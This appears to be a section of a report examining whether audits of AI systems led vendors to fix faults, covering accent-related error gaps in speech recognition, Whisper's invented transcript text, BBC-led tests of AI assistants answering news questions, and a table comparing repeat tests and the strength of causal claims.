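Metzger and colleagues come closest to a proper repeat test, because they sent the same recordings to 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. For each of eight datasets, they compared the error rate for a standard accent (American or southern British) with the rate for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap across the systems ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers in one dataset to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

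The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of these, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. Error rates for some accents rose sharply between generations of systems, by as much as 65 points.

With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about 0.5 to count as significant. The test could therefore easily miss a modest improvement, and the other six results don't prove that nothing changed. The study also can't show how Amazon or Apple responded to the 2020 audit, because most of the accents were those of second-language English speakers and the systems came from different organisations, including some that audit had not tested. It does undermine the assumption that bigger models will close such gaps on their own.

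Developers may not notice when a new version gets worse for some speakers. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 uses of test datasets in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 involved datasets explicitly covering a range of accents. Mojarad and Tang describe results for African American English as uneven even after systems grew much larger. OpenAI trained Whisper, for example, on 680,000 hours of speech.

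### Whisper's invented sentences

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran Whisper on the 187 audio segments for which it had invented text that spring. It invented text for far fewer of them.

That result is encouraging but exaggerates the improvement if failures are partly random. Suppose 1,000 recordings each have a one-in-five chance of triggering invented text on any run. About 200 will fail the first time. If an auditor reruns only those 200 on unchanged software, about 40 will fail again, and the product will seem to have improved by 80%. The researchers reduced this problem by checking that the 187 segments failed reliably. But they did not rerun the other 12,953 segments, some of which might have begun to fail.

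The rerun took place before the study came out in 2024, so publication can't have caused the improvement.

OpenAI later added settings to Whisper to reduce invented text, including one for long silences. Evidence that they work is mixed. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) used the silence setting on recordings of poetry readings and talks and found no invented text after the end of the audio in its main trial. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the setting helped only slightly on audio with added noise or silence. These results can both be right, since the second test used material likely to provoke invented text. The settings also protect only users who know about them and switch them on.

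The underlying fault, Whisper producing text when no one is speaking, has persisted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In September 2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reported that Whisper still did this, though it transcribed real speech extremely well.

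Whisper is difficult to fix completely because OpenAI released the models for anyone to download. A change to OpenAI's own service doesn't update the older copy a hospital supplier may be running. Other developers have also trained models on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass its faults on to products that OpenAI doesn't control.

### AI assistants and the news

Broadcasters have twice tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In the first test, which the BBC published in February 2025, its journalists judged that 51% of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity had significant problems. In the second, published that October by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), the figure was 45%.

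The 6-point difference does not measure improvement, because the second round involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries working in 14 languages. The organisers did report some progress when they compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds, though errors remained common. The companies were releasing new models throughout this period, and there was no similar untested assistant for comparison, so any progress may have had nothing to do with the first report.

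### The repeat tests compared

Where the evidence allows, the last column of the table shows separately whether a particular change to the product reduced the fault and whether an audit led the vendor to make that change.

| Audit | Reported change | Repeat test | Size of change | Strength of the causal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades (IBM, Microsoft, Face++) | New versions within 190 days | Same photographs, 15 months later | Error gaps down 17.7, 19.3 and 30.1 points | Fairly strong that the audit prompted action at IBM and Microsoft, weaker for Face++; its share of the improvement is unknown |
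| NIST's face recognition tests | Successive new versions | Same test conditions over several years | All three ratios fell at three of eight companies and rose at SenseTime | Moderate for one vendor, whose chief scientist credits the tests; weak for the industry |
| Audits of Meta's adverts | Variance Reduction System, after a legal settlement | Same adverts with and without the system | Racial variance below 10% in all 18 pairs labelled as housing, but 9.8% fewer people reached; little change under job and credit labels | Strong that the system changed delivery; audits contributed evidence, but the settlement compelled the change |
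| 2020 audit of five speech services | Newer models | None on the same recordings; the nearest test covers 16 systems and other accents | Gap narrowed significantly in two of eight datasets | No basis for a causal claim |
| Whisper's invented text | Updates and optional settings | Rerun of the 187 failed segments, then new tests on other audio | Far fewer failures in the rerun; the fault persists on audio without speech | Weak, since the rerun came before publication |
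| AI assistants and the news | New models | Second round with more countries and languages | Some improvement in the BBC's own results | Weak, with no comparison group |
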